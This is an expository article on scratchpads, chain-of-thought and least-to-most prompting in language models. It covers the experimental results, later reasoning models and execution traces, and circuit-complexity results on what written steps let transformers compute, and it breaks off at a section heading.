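# Scratchpads and Least-to-Most Prompting: Written Intermediate Steps and Problem Decomposition in Language Models

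## How a language model computes an answer, and three ways of making it show its work

Scratchpads, chain-of-thought prompting and least-to-most prompting are techniques that make a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, write out intermediate results before it gives an answer. Researchers working at Google introduced all three between November 2021 and May 2022. Models at the time wrote fluent prose and simple programs but were poor at calculation. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues noted in *Show Your Work* (2021) that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. The techniques change the text a model writes before its answer and leave the model's design as it was.

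### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) describes the usual scheme, in which common words stay whole, rare ones break into fragments, and each token gets an ID number and then a vector, a list of numbers the network can compute with. The model turns the text so far into a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass and yields one new token, so a hundred-token paragraph takes a hundred passes.

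Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and update these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, lets each token take in information from the tokens before it. The model computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token's vector x. It compares the query of token i with the key of each token j up to and including i, converts the scores q·k/√d (where d is the length of the key vectors) into positive attention weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. In "river bank", the vector for "bank" would draw heavily on "river" and so represent the side of a river. In the second step, a small network transforms each vector separately, and the results go to the next layer. The model's parameters, also called its weights, are learned in training and stay the same while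 the model answers.

Engineers choose the number of layers when they design the model, and every forward pass goes through each layer once. The model therefore performs the same number of consecutive operations before producing the next token, whether the prompt is "2 + 2 =" or a problem that needs ten dependent calculations. A longer question requires more arithmetic, since each of its tokens has its own vector in every layer, but the model does this extra work in parallel, so the number of consecutive operations stays the same. Nye and colleagues suggested that this limit was at least part of the reason large models failed at multi-step calculation.

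When a model answers directly, with no written working first, it has to compute the answer in a single pass through its layers, or in a few passes if the answer is several tokens long. A single pass can handle some multi-step questions. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, describes experiments on two-step factual questions in which early layers identify the intermediate person or thing and later layers use it to reach the answer. But all the steps have to fit within the model's layers, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that for some tasks this caps the accuracy of any transformer, however it was trained.

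Written steps avoid this limit because each new token becomes input to the next pass, which feeds a result from the top layer back in at the bottom. If a model has L layers and writes T tokens of working, its answer can draw on roughly L × (T + 1) layers of computation in sequence, instead of L. For a model with 100 layers and 40 tokens of working, that is 4,100 layers instead of 100.

### Exemplars in the prompt, or further training

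There are two main ways to get a model to produce such working, or to do any other task. Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples, called exemplars, into the prompt, which is the text the model continues. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, made this method popular. Its prompts typically held 10 to 100 exemplars, and the model's weights did not change. A prompt with an instruction but no exemplars is called zero-shot.

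Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further on examples of the task, adjusting them bit by bit to reduce its errors. This needs more data and hardware than prompting. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (2024) puts the graphics memory for fully fine-tuning a fairly small model, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, at 152 GB or more. But the effect of fine-tuning lasts, whereas exemplars work only while they are in the prompt.

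### One problem, four answers

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this problem as its opening illustration. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now?

| Technique | What the model writes |
| --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 27 |
| Scratchpad | start: 23; lunch −20: 3; bought +6: 9; total: 9 |
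| Chain of thought | The cafeteria began with 23 apples. Lunch took 20, and 23 − 20 = 3. Then it bought 6, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |
| Least-to-most prompting | Subproblems: How many apples remained after lunch? How many are there now? Then, in reply to the first: 23 − 20 = 3. Then, with that reply in the prompt: 3 + 6 = 9. |

The direct answer and the chain of thought are model outputs from Wei and colleagues, with the chain of thought slightly reworded. The other two rows adapt the same problem to the formats of the other techniques. The wrong answer, 27, is odd because you can't get it by adding or subtracting 23, 20 and 6, using each at most once.

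A scratchpad has a fixed format, and the researcher decides in advance which intermediate states it includes. For the sum 29 + 57, the format used by Nye and colleagues starts with an opening marker, followed by a line with the digits still to add and a carry of 0, a line with the 6 and a carry of 1, a line with 86 and a carry of 0, a closing marker, and the answer. The model usually learns the format by fine-tuning on many such records, though Nye and colleagues also got improvements from few-shot prompts. They worked with addition, polynomials and Python programs, where the correct intermediate states are unambiguous. A word problem about apples has no set list of states, so the entry in the table had to be made up. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), an early survey, therefore classes scratchpads as a forerunner of chain of thought for a specific kind of problem.

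A chain of thought is written in ordinary language, with no rules about what it must record. Wei and colleagues used few-shot prompting to get models to produce one. They wrote eight exemplars by hand, each with a question, a worked solution in plain English and an answer, and used the same eight for four benchmarks of math word problems. A fifth benchmark was multiple choice and had four exemplars of its own. On GSM8K, the hardest of these benchmarks, the largest GPT-3 model and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM were more than twice as accurate as they were with exemplars that lacked worked solutions. On single-step problems, accuracy improved little or even fell.

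The gains also depended on model size. In 2022 they appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer on GSM8K. They found that 48 were sound and the other two had reached it by luck. Of 50 chains with wrong answers, 46% were nearly right, with an arithmetic slip or one missing step. When the exemplars gave the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with direct answers, as one would expect, since later text cannot affect a token the model has already written.

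A similar result had appeared a little earlier in fine-tuning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on full solutions and 5.2% after fine-tuning on answers alone.

Exemplars turned out to be unnecessary. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, put the words "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. A second prompt then gave the model the question, its own reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", so that it would finish with a clear answer. They tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems. The results make it possible to separate the effect of the exemplars from that of the steps.

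| Prompt | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No exemplars, direct answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight exemplars, direct answer | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| No exemplars, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight exemplars with chains of thought | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On both benchmarks, the steps helped much more than the exemplars. The exemplars also helped, though, and Kojima and colleagues found that their sentence brought no improvement on two commonsense benchmarks. These results are from a 2022 model. By September 2024, leading models did so well on GSM8K that it was no longer useful for telling them apart, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

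Least-to-most prompting separates planning from solving. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes a method with two stages. In the first, the prompt shows examples of problems split into easier ones, followed by the new problem, and the model replies with a list of subproblems. The original question is added to the end of that list. In the second, the prompt shows examples of subproblems with their solutions, followed by the first item on the list. The model's reply is added to the prompt, followed by the next item, and this repeats until the model has answered the original question. When the model reaches the question of how many apples the cafeteria has now, the prompt already contains the 3 that remained after lunch, so the model only has to do an addition.

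In least-to-most prompting, the model lists the subproblems before solving any of them and, in the full version, gets a new prompt for each. A chain of thought also breaks the problem up, but does so along the way, so the two methods are more alike than their names suggest. For GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues even put the list and the solutions into a single reply, and made the chain-of-thought prompt for their comparison by deleting the list. They hoped least-to-most prompting would let a model solve problems harder than its exemplars, since chain-of-thought prompting did badly on such problems.

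The name "least-to-most prompting" comes from educational psychology, where it means giving a learner increasing help with the same task. A University of North Carolina module for teaching toddlers with autism, *Least-to-Most Prompting*, gives the example of a child with food around the mouth. The adult tells the child to wipe it and waits, then points to the napkin, then demonstrates the wiping, and finally guides the child's hand. With language models, the term means working through subproblems of increasing difficulty, from the easiest up to the original question.

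### From prompts to reasoning models

The scratchpad paper appeared in November 2021 and the few-shot chain-of-thought paper in January 2022. "Let's think step by step" and least-to-most prompting both followed in May 2022. For about the next two years, users mostly had to ask for written working. Then, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its model o1 and the first of what people now call reasoning models.

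A reasoning model is a model whose developers have trained it, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning the model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn a reward more likely. OpenAI published few details of its procedure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave a full recipe. For the version called R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for keeping to a format that put the reasoning first, and for nothing else. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group: attempt i, with reward rᵢ, counted as better or worse than expected by the amount

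Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Nobody graded the reasoning itself, but it grew longer during training, and the model began to check its results and try other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model was instructed from the start to reason before answering, so it did not come up with written steps entirely on its own, but training made them longer and better.

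Reasoning models have since become the models used for the hardest work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the use of extra computing power for intermediate steps as one of the main sources of recent progress, especially in mathematics, coding and science. Halverson mentions that in May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model produced a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Users don't need to ask reasoning models to think step by step.

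That makes the old prompts look dated, but two of the original questions remain open. The first is whether the model needs the intermediate results in the written steps, or whether the additional forward passes would help whatever the text contained. The second is when the steps are worth having, since every token requires another forward pass and every step is another chance to make a mistake.

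## Scratchpads: training a model to write out its working

The scratchpad grew out of a weakness in models that write code. In 2021, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters could write many short Python programs correctly but was bad at predicting their output. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), whose team overlapped with the scratchpad team, tested the model on functions from MBPP, a collection of 1,000 short Python problems. When the prompt contained only a function's code, the model predicted the output correctly 16.4% of the time. With two examples of inputs and outputs instead of the code, it was right 27.2% of the time, and no prompt got it above 29%. It seems to have been guessing from the examples more than reading the program. Fine-tuning on inputs and outputs raised the code-only figure to just 20.8%, and the team suspected that more detailed execution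 data would help.

Nye and colleagues changed only the text the model learned to produce. Ordinary fine-tuning would pair the input "2 9 + 5 7" with the target "8 6". They added the steps of the calculation to the target, before the answer. The model is trained on the input and the whole target, but at test time it gets only the input and has to write the steps itself.

### The three formats

For 29 + 57, the working between the opening and closing markers has four lines:

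| Line of working | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | All the digits are still to be added. There is nothing after the comma because the answer has no digits yet, and the carry, C, is 0. |
| `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | 9 + 7 = 16, so 6 goes into the answer and 1 into the carry. The 9 and the 7 are gone. |
| `, 8 6 C: 0` | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, which goes in front of the 6. No digits remain and the carry is 0. |
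| `0 8 6` | The final carry goes in front of the other digits. |

The answer, 8 6, comes after the closing marker, without the leading zero. Each line contains the remaining digits, the answer so far and the carry, which is all the model needs to write the next line. So each step only requires adding two digits and a carry and copying the rest, however long the numbers are. The spaces make each digit a separate token. Without them, the model might receive 29 as a single token and would need to have learned which digits that token contains.

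The format for polynomials is less detailed. To evaluate −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the model writes one line per term with its value (−7, 7 and 5) and then the total, 5. It doesn't write out the powers or multiplications, so it has to compute each term, and then the total, in a single step.

For Python programs, the scratchpad is an execution trace, which is a record of what happens as the program runs. It alternates between the line of code that has just run and the state of the variables afterwards, written in JSON, a common text format that pairs names with values. Take a function that adds 2 to its input `v0`, doubles the result, multiplies it by 1 and returns it. If the input is 8, the main part of the trace looks like this:

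| Line executed | State of the variables afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| `output = f(8)` | `{"v0": 8}` |
| `v0 += 2` | `{"v0": 10}` |
| `v0 *= 2` | `{"v0": 20}` |
| `v0 *= 1` | `{"v0": 20}` |
| `return v0` | `{"output": 20}` |

If a loop runs fifty times, its lines appear in the trace fifty times, so even a three-line program can have a very long trace. Unlike the other formats, traces don't require anyone to design the intermediate states, because the Python interpreter can produce a correct trace for any program that runs, including programs for addition or polynomials.

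### Why the steps should help

Nye and colleagues gave four reasons to expect a benefit. One is that the model can use more forward passes on a longer problem. Another is that the model can write a result down and find it again through attention, so it doesn't have to hold every intermediate value in its internal vectors.

They also expected writing out the steps to limit the build-up of small errors. Inside the network, a carry is a pattern of continuous numbers, and a slight inaccuracy can grow as later computations build on it. To write the carry down, the model has to choose a token, 0 or 1. If its internal state points mostly towards 1, it writes 1, and the next step starts from that exact value.

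The drawback is that a wrong token is completely wrong, and later steps build on it. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, measured both effects in Meta's Code World Model, which learned from Python traces much like the one above. The test programs rearranged the values of five variables up to 128 times. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 rearrangements, usually because the model wrote the wrong next line of code, which corrupted every later state. When Rahmani inserted the correct line at each step and left only the variables to the model, accuracy was still 90% after 128 steps. Written states can therefore support a long computation, provided the model keeps track of which line runs next.

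Rahmani could find this cause because he could read the model's mistakes, which is the remaining reason on the 2021 list. A direct answer of 27 doesn't show what went wrong, but a scratchpad may include the line where the error starts, and researchers can then change the format. Nye and colleagues found this useful in their own work.

### Addition and polynomials

For the addition experiment, Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. They trained comparison models on the same sums with only the answers. There are about 10¹⁶ such pairs of numbers, so memorizing the training set would not have helped much on the test.

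Above a certain size, models with scratchpads could solve new sums of the lengths they had trained on, while models that answered directly could not, even at 1 billion parameters. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were absent from training, the direct-answer models failed completely, but the scratchpad models became more accurate as they grew larger. This was an early sign of length generalization, which later researchers tested much more rigorously.

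The polynomials had a degree of at most three, whole-number coefficients and results between −1,000 and 1,000. For this task, the team tried few-shot prompting as well as fine-tuning.

| Method | Direct answer (%) | Scratchpad (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few-shot, 137-billion-parameter model, four exemplars | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Fine-tuning, 8-billion-parameter model, 10,000 examples | 31.8 | 50.7 |

The scratchpad helped in both cases, but it did not make up for a lack of training. The small model, fine-tuned to answer directly, beat the large model, which had a scratchpad but only four exemplars. Even in the best case, half the answers were wrong. One likely reason is that the scratchpad format is too coarse to include the several multiplications needed to evaluate a term like −7x³ at x = 9.

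### Synthetic programs and a relaxed scoring rule

Nye and colleagues started with artificial programs made of small integers, simple loops and if-statements, using 400 for training and 200 for testing. With three examples in the prompt, the 137-billion-parameter model predicted the result correctly for 11% of the test programs when it answered directly and for 26.5% when it wrote a trace. After fine-tuning, the figures were 20% and 41.5%.

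The team changed the scoring rule for the condition that produced the 26.5%. The original rule used the value of `output` in the last line of the trace, but the prompted model kept using the function's own variable name to the end. For the program in the table above, it wrote a final state of `{"v0": 20}` where the correct one is `{"output": 20}`. Its accuracy under the original rule was close to zero, so the team accepted the value of `v0`.

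This seems reasonable for testing whether the model can follow a computation, since 20 is the right number. But it means the prompted model had not fully learned the format from three exemplars, and the team changed the rule after seeing the outputs. The fine-tuned comparison, 20% against 41.5%, is better evidence because it needed no such change.

### Real programs and the need for data

The results on real programs were much less clear-cut. Nye and colleagues went back to MBPP, whose functions use strings, dictionaries, library calls and recursion. They had 374 training tasks with three inputs each, and counted a test task as solved only if the model got all three outputs right. By that measure, the model solved 10.3% of tasks when it answered directly and 5.1% when it used the scratchpad.

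They then had the model enlarge its own training set. It wrote 80 candidate programs for each of the 374 tasks, and the Python interpreter ran them on the original inputs. Discarding the programs that crashed left about 17,000 new ones. Many didn't solve the intended problem, but this did no harm because their traces still correctly recorded what the programs did. With this extra data, the score with the scratchpad rose to 17.3%, while the score for direct answers fell to 5.1%.

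Two more sources of data helped further. One was roughly nine million single lines of Python, each with the values of its variables before and after it ran. The other was 670,904 traces of programs that people had submitted to coding competitions, including faulty programs, whose traces ended with the error message.

| Training data | Direct: tasks solved (%) | Scratchpad: tasks solved (%) | Direct: single outputs right (%) | Scratchpad: single outputs right (%) | Scratchpad: whole trace right (%) |
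| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 374 tasks | 10.3 | 5.1 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 6.7 |
| With model-written programs | 5.1 | 17.3 | 12.3 | 35.5 | 26.8 |
| Also single lines | not tested | 23.4 | not tested | 43.5 | 40.2 |
| Also competition programs | not tested | 25.2 | not tested | 45.3 | 42.1 |
| Also both | not tested | 26.6 | not tested | 46.0 | 41.9 |

With little training data, the scratchpad did worse on the main measure, but the gap is smaller than the scores of 10.3% and 5.1% make it look. The test set had 212 tasks, so those scores represent about 22 tasks and 11. The scratchpad actually got slightly more individual outputs right, but they were spread across more tasks, so it seldom got all three outputs for a task right, as the main measure required.

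With 374 training tasks, the scratchpad model got 24.6% of outputs right but only 6.7% of traces (last column of the table), so most of its right answers came with a mistake in the working. With all the data, about nine in ten right answers had a perfect trace. The model could apparently imitate the look of a trace after a small set of examples, but it needed far more to learn what each line of Python does.

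It is less clear why the additional programs hurt direct answers, and Nye and colleagues offer no explanation. One possibility is that the new data contained dozens of different programs for the same task and inputs, with different outputs. This would make outputs hard to predict for a model that guesses from the general look of a task, whereas a trace at least shows where two programs diverge.

Nobody trained a direct-answer model on the last two sources, so there is no direct-answer result to compare with the 26.6%. Comparing it with the 10.3% would mix the effect of the scratchpad with the effect of millions of additional examples. The fair comparisons are in the first two rows, where one favors the scratchpad and the other favors direct answers.

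### Traces that didn't fit

The results cover 212 of MBPP's 500 test tasks. These are the tasks whose traces fitted into 512 tokens, the most the model could write in one go, for all three inputs. Nye and colleagues applied the same selection to direct answers so that the limit would not affect the comparison, and treated longer windows as a separate problem.

That makes the comparison fair for short traces, but it leaves out more than half of the tasks, including the ones that run longest. The limit hardly affects direct answers, which take a few tokens however long the program runs. The best scratchpad model solved about 56 of the 212 tasks, which would be about 11% of the full 500 if it had run out of room on the other 288.

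Before the training, the model could write a correct program for 62% of MBPP tasks, with 80 tries at each. Afterwards, it could do so for 54%. Nye and colleagues took this as a sign that the model's other abilities had largely survived, which is true. But they had hoped for models that understand the code they write, and the training made this model worse at writing code even as it improved at tracing it.

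### Does the model need the steps when it answers?

In all of these comparisons, the scratchpad model had a second advantage because its training examples contained much more information. A model shown only "8 6" has to learn carrying without being shown the steps, whereas the scratchpad spells them out. Perhaps the steps were just better training material, and a model trained on them would add well even without writing anything down.

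Nye and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see whether the rest works without it. They took the addition models that had learned to use a scratchpad and trained them further to give the answer directly. If the benefit came from what the models had learned about addition, they should then have beaten models that had never seen a scratchpad, but they showed no significant advantage.

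For addition, at least, this rules out the idea that the steps help only during training, because the model also needs the working when it answers. Nye and colleagues conclude only that the additional information in training does not seem *solely* responsible for the improvement, so it may still matter. In the abstract of a 2022 workshop version, they suggest that supervised steps give the model a better learning signal, and that it gets the final result right more often because each step is easier to predict. Both ideas fit the ablation if the model learns how to do individual steps, since that is of little use when it has to skip to the final answer.

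The ablation tested a sudden switch, though, and the second round of training may have overwritten some of what the first had taught. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) removes the steps gradually. The model first trains on the full working and the answer, then is fine-tuned in stages on slightly shorter working each time, until it has to produce the answer alone. This lets it absorb some of the steps into its internal computation. So the 2021 result doesn't show that a model can never learn to do without written steps. It also doesn't show whether the content of the steps matters or only the number of tokens, because the direct-answer models had neither the steps nor the extra tokens.

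### Execution traces since 2021

The 2021 experiments were small by later standards, and researchers have since repeated the main one on a larger scale. *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) reused the nine million single lines as the first stage of training, followed by examples from the official Python tutorial and then whole programs. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, rebuilt the original scratchpad with about 300,000 functions and a limit of 8,192 tokens, though their model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, was a small fraction of the size of Google's. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions, it predicted 49.3% of outputs correctly after training on direct answers and 78.7% with a scratchpad. The scratchpad therefore gave a large advantage with enough data and a high enough token limit,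 and there was no sign of the failure on 374 tasks.

Length remained a problem. On MBPP functions with nested loops, the scratchpad scored 64.5%, against 47.3% for direct answers. Writing only the variables that had changed at each step, instead of all of them, raised the score to 77.4%. On some longer runs, the original format did no better than direct answers. One test program counted how many steps a number takes to reach 1 under the Collatz rule (halve it if it is even, otherwise triple it and add 1). The scratchpad and the direct answer were each right for four of nine inputs. A version that replaced the old state with the new one, instead of keeping the full history, was right for eight.

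Meta used the idea to train a full-sized general model. *CWM* (2025), from the company's FAIR CodeGen Team, describes the Code World Model that Rahmani later examined. The model has 32 billion parameters, and its training data included traces of more than 120 million functions along with much other material. On CRUXEval it scored 66.6% with direct answers, 87.7% when it wrote a full trace, and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language. The traces averaged 497 tokens, compared with 1,164 for the ordinary-language reasoning.

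Free-form reasoning moved ahead only after the model's final stage of training, which used reinforcement learning. Before that stage, the trace scored 87.3% and free-form reasoning scored 83.3%. Reinforcement learning improved the free-form reasoning and left the trace's score about the same. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) combines the two approaches by inserting print statements into a program and using reinforcement learning to train a model to predict what they will print on the way to the final output.

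Traces are less reliable for strings. Rahmani found that strings made up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the Code World Model's wrong answers. The cause appears to be tokenization. A separator such as "-." can be one token when it stands alone but be split up or merged with its neighbours inside a longer string, so the model fails to find it. The 2021 addition format prevented this problem by putting spaces between digits, but a model tracing real programs has to process strings as they are written.

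There is also little evidence so far for the hope, held in 2021, that a model able to trace programs would write better ones. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues mixed traces into ordinary training on code and saw no conclusive improvement in the programs the model wrote. Meta tried the same with an 8-billion-parameter model. According to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), traces raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Researchers have also looked for other uses for tracing. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), Beck, Gehring and colleagues trained models to imitate a debugger, the tool programmers use to pause a program and inspect it. Such a model can jump to a chosen line without writing out every state before it, and can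 work on incomplete code that won't run.

Current models still depend on written steps for this task, even without special training on traces. The October 2026 study *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* tested several models on 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard competition problems, without letting the models run code. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model tested, answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with high reasoning and 25.2% with minimum reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 63.8% and 8.6% correctly. Reasoning settings differ between companies, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

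With high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 93.0% of final outputs on shorter runs and 77.0% on longer ones. It scored 65.5% when asked for the values of variables partway through a loop, which are exactly what a 2021 scratchpad would have had to record. The final output is easier to get right than these intermediate values, perhaps partly because a model that reasons freely can often find a shortcut to it.

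### From fixed formats to reinforcement learning

However much data is available, a fixed format requires a program that already produces the correct steps, and most problems worth asking about have no such program. Nye and colleagues called removing this requirement the clear next step and suggested reinforcement learning. The model would receive a reward for a correct answer, reduced according to how many scratchpad tokens it used. They hoped the skill would carry over between tasks, so that a model might use what it had learned about long addition to evaluate a polynomial.

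*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) took a first step in that direction a few months later. A 6-billion-parameter model wrote its own addition scratchpads, trained on those that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. It reached 89.5% accuracy on sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used full reinforcement learning in 2025, but without the proposed penalty for length.

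## Why written steps extend what a transformer can compute

Nye and colleagues gave four reasons to expect scratchpads to help, one of which was that they give the model extra forward passes. Since 2023, theorists have formalized this reason by proving which problems a transformer can solve with a given number of written steps. Their proofs compare the transformer with a Boolean circuit, a much older and better understood model of computation.

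### A forward pass as a circuit

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates, with no loops, that turns input bits into an answer. Each gate applies AND, OR or NOT to the bits it receives and outputs a new bit. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes. Each circuit handles inputs of a single length n, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

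*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual way to turn a forward pass into such a circuit. Every number inside the model is written in bits, so the sums and products in a layer become small circuits. Attention also averages over all n tokens, which requires a gate that can count, called a majority gate. It outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. With these gates, each layer of the transformer becomes a fixed number of layers of gates. If that number is 20, a model with 100 layers has a circuit depth of 2,000, regardless of prompt length. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider, but the number of gates grows only as a power of n.

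A single forward pass is therefore in the class TC0. This table also lists the classes discussed below, each of which contains the ones above it.

| Class | Problems it contains |
| --- | --- |
| AC0 | Those that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs |
| TC0 | The same, with majority gates as well |
| NC1 | Those that circuits of polynomial size can solve with two-input gates and a depth proportional to log n |
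| L | Those that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| P | Those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Each written token adds a forward pass, which is another copy of the circuit that takes the previous copy's output as an input. With T tokens, T + 1 copies run in sequence, and since T can grow with n, the total depth is no longer fixed.

The token is the only thing that goes from the top of the network back to the bottom. In later passes the model can attend to vectors from earlier ones, but layer 5 at a new token reads only what layer 4 produced at the old ones, so no path through the vectors is longer than the stack of layers. (This is also why a filler token that is the same in every case, such as a dot, adds gates but no depth.)

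### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them n times. The input is the list of swaps, and the question is what order the cups end up in. With written steps, the model can record the order after each swap:

| Swap positions | Order written down |
| --- | --- |
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D B E A |

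Each line depends only on the line before it and one swap from the input. Five cups have 120 possible orders and there are 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. To write each line, the model has to find the last order it wrote and the next swap, then look up the result. This takes the same few layers for every swap, so a sequence of n swaps takes n lookups.

A model that answers directly has to get from the list of swaps to the final order in one pass. With two cups, it could count the swaps, which majority gates do well, because an even number of swaps puts the cups back where they started. With five cups, the order of the swaps matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns A B C D E into B C A D E, but making the same swaps in reverse order gives C A B D E.

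A faster method than going swap by swap is to combine the swaps in pairs, so that each pair becomes a single rearrangement, then combine those in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 swaps this takes ten rounds. In general it takes about log₂ n rounds, which is why the problem is in NC1, but the number of rounds still grows with n.

Most complexity theorists think no method can track the cups at a fixed depth, because it would make TC0 and NC1 the same class, which they doubt. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that any problem in NC1 can be turned into a question about the result of a series of rearrangements of five objects. A fixed-depth circuit for the cups would therefore solve everything in NC1. Five is the smallest number for which this works. With four cups, the problem breaks down into counting problems that TC0 circuits can solve.

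The claim is that no single depth is enough for every n, not that a particular model fails at a particular number of swaps. A thousand swaps would need only ten rounds of pairing, and a model with 100 layers has room for many rounds.

### How much a given number of steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the model's power depends on t(n), the number of written tokens it may use on an input of length n. They assumed log precision, meaning that each number in the model may have a number of bits proportional to log(n + t(n)). That is just enough to store a position in the text. Writing CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t tokens, their main result is

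TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n), and CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²) up to logarithmic factors,

where TIME and SPACE are the problems a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within that much time or memory. The square comes from attention, since each new token may look at all the earlier ones.

If the number of steps grows only as log n, the model gains almost nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal placed such transformers within L and could not find any concrete problem on which so few steps would help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, lowered the upper bound back to TC0. If a model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible texts. A circuit can test them all in parallel, checking whether each token is what the model would have written at that point, and exactly one text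 passes. With about log n tokens, the number of texts is still only polynomial in n, so the circuit has fixed depth and polynomial size.

With a number of steps proportional to n, the model can recognize every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize in one pass. The cup game is an example with 120 states. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, though Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model that many times would probably be impractical.

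Their proof makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, which moves back and forth along a tape, reading and overwriting symbols. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. The transformer can't erase earlier tokens, so to find the symbol in the current cell, it has to add up all the past moves to get the machine's position, find the last time the machine was there, and read what was written then.

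The awkward part is the adding up, because attention produces averages. If the machine is at cell 3 after 10 moves and again after 40, the averages are 3/10 and 3/40, and these don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore pair each average with 1/i, where i is the number of moves, and apply layer normalization, a standard transformer operation that rescales a vector:

φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y).

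The pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.075, 0.025) both have the ratio 3 to 1, so they become the same vector after rescaling. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the positions are equal and less than 1 otherwise, which lets attention find the right earlier token. This method requires a slightly non-standard transformer in which layers can normalize part of a vector instead of all of it, a token can't attend to itself, and attention is split evenly among the best matches. The upper bounds hold without these changes.

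Li and colleagues studied transformers with constant precision, where the number of bits doesn't grow with the input. This is closer to real models, which mostly use 16- or 32-bit numbers. They proved that with T written tokens, and vectors whose length grows as log n for inputs of length n, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. Each token records the value of one gate, and the model uses attention to fetch the values that gate depends on. The proof makes the generous assumption that a different transformer can be used for each input length.

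| Written steps | Log precision | Constant precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Only problems in AC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in TC0 | Only problems in AC0 |
| About n | All regular languages, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | All regular languages |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | Everything in P, and more because each input length can have its own model |

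Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that a model with constant precision can't spread its attention evenly over a long text, because the weight on each of n tokens, 1/n, eventually becomes too small to represent. This is why most theorists prefer log precision.

### The fewest steps that are enough

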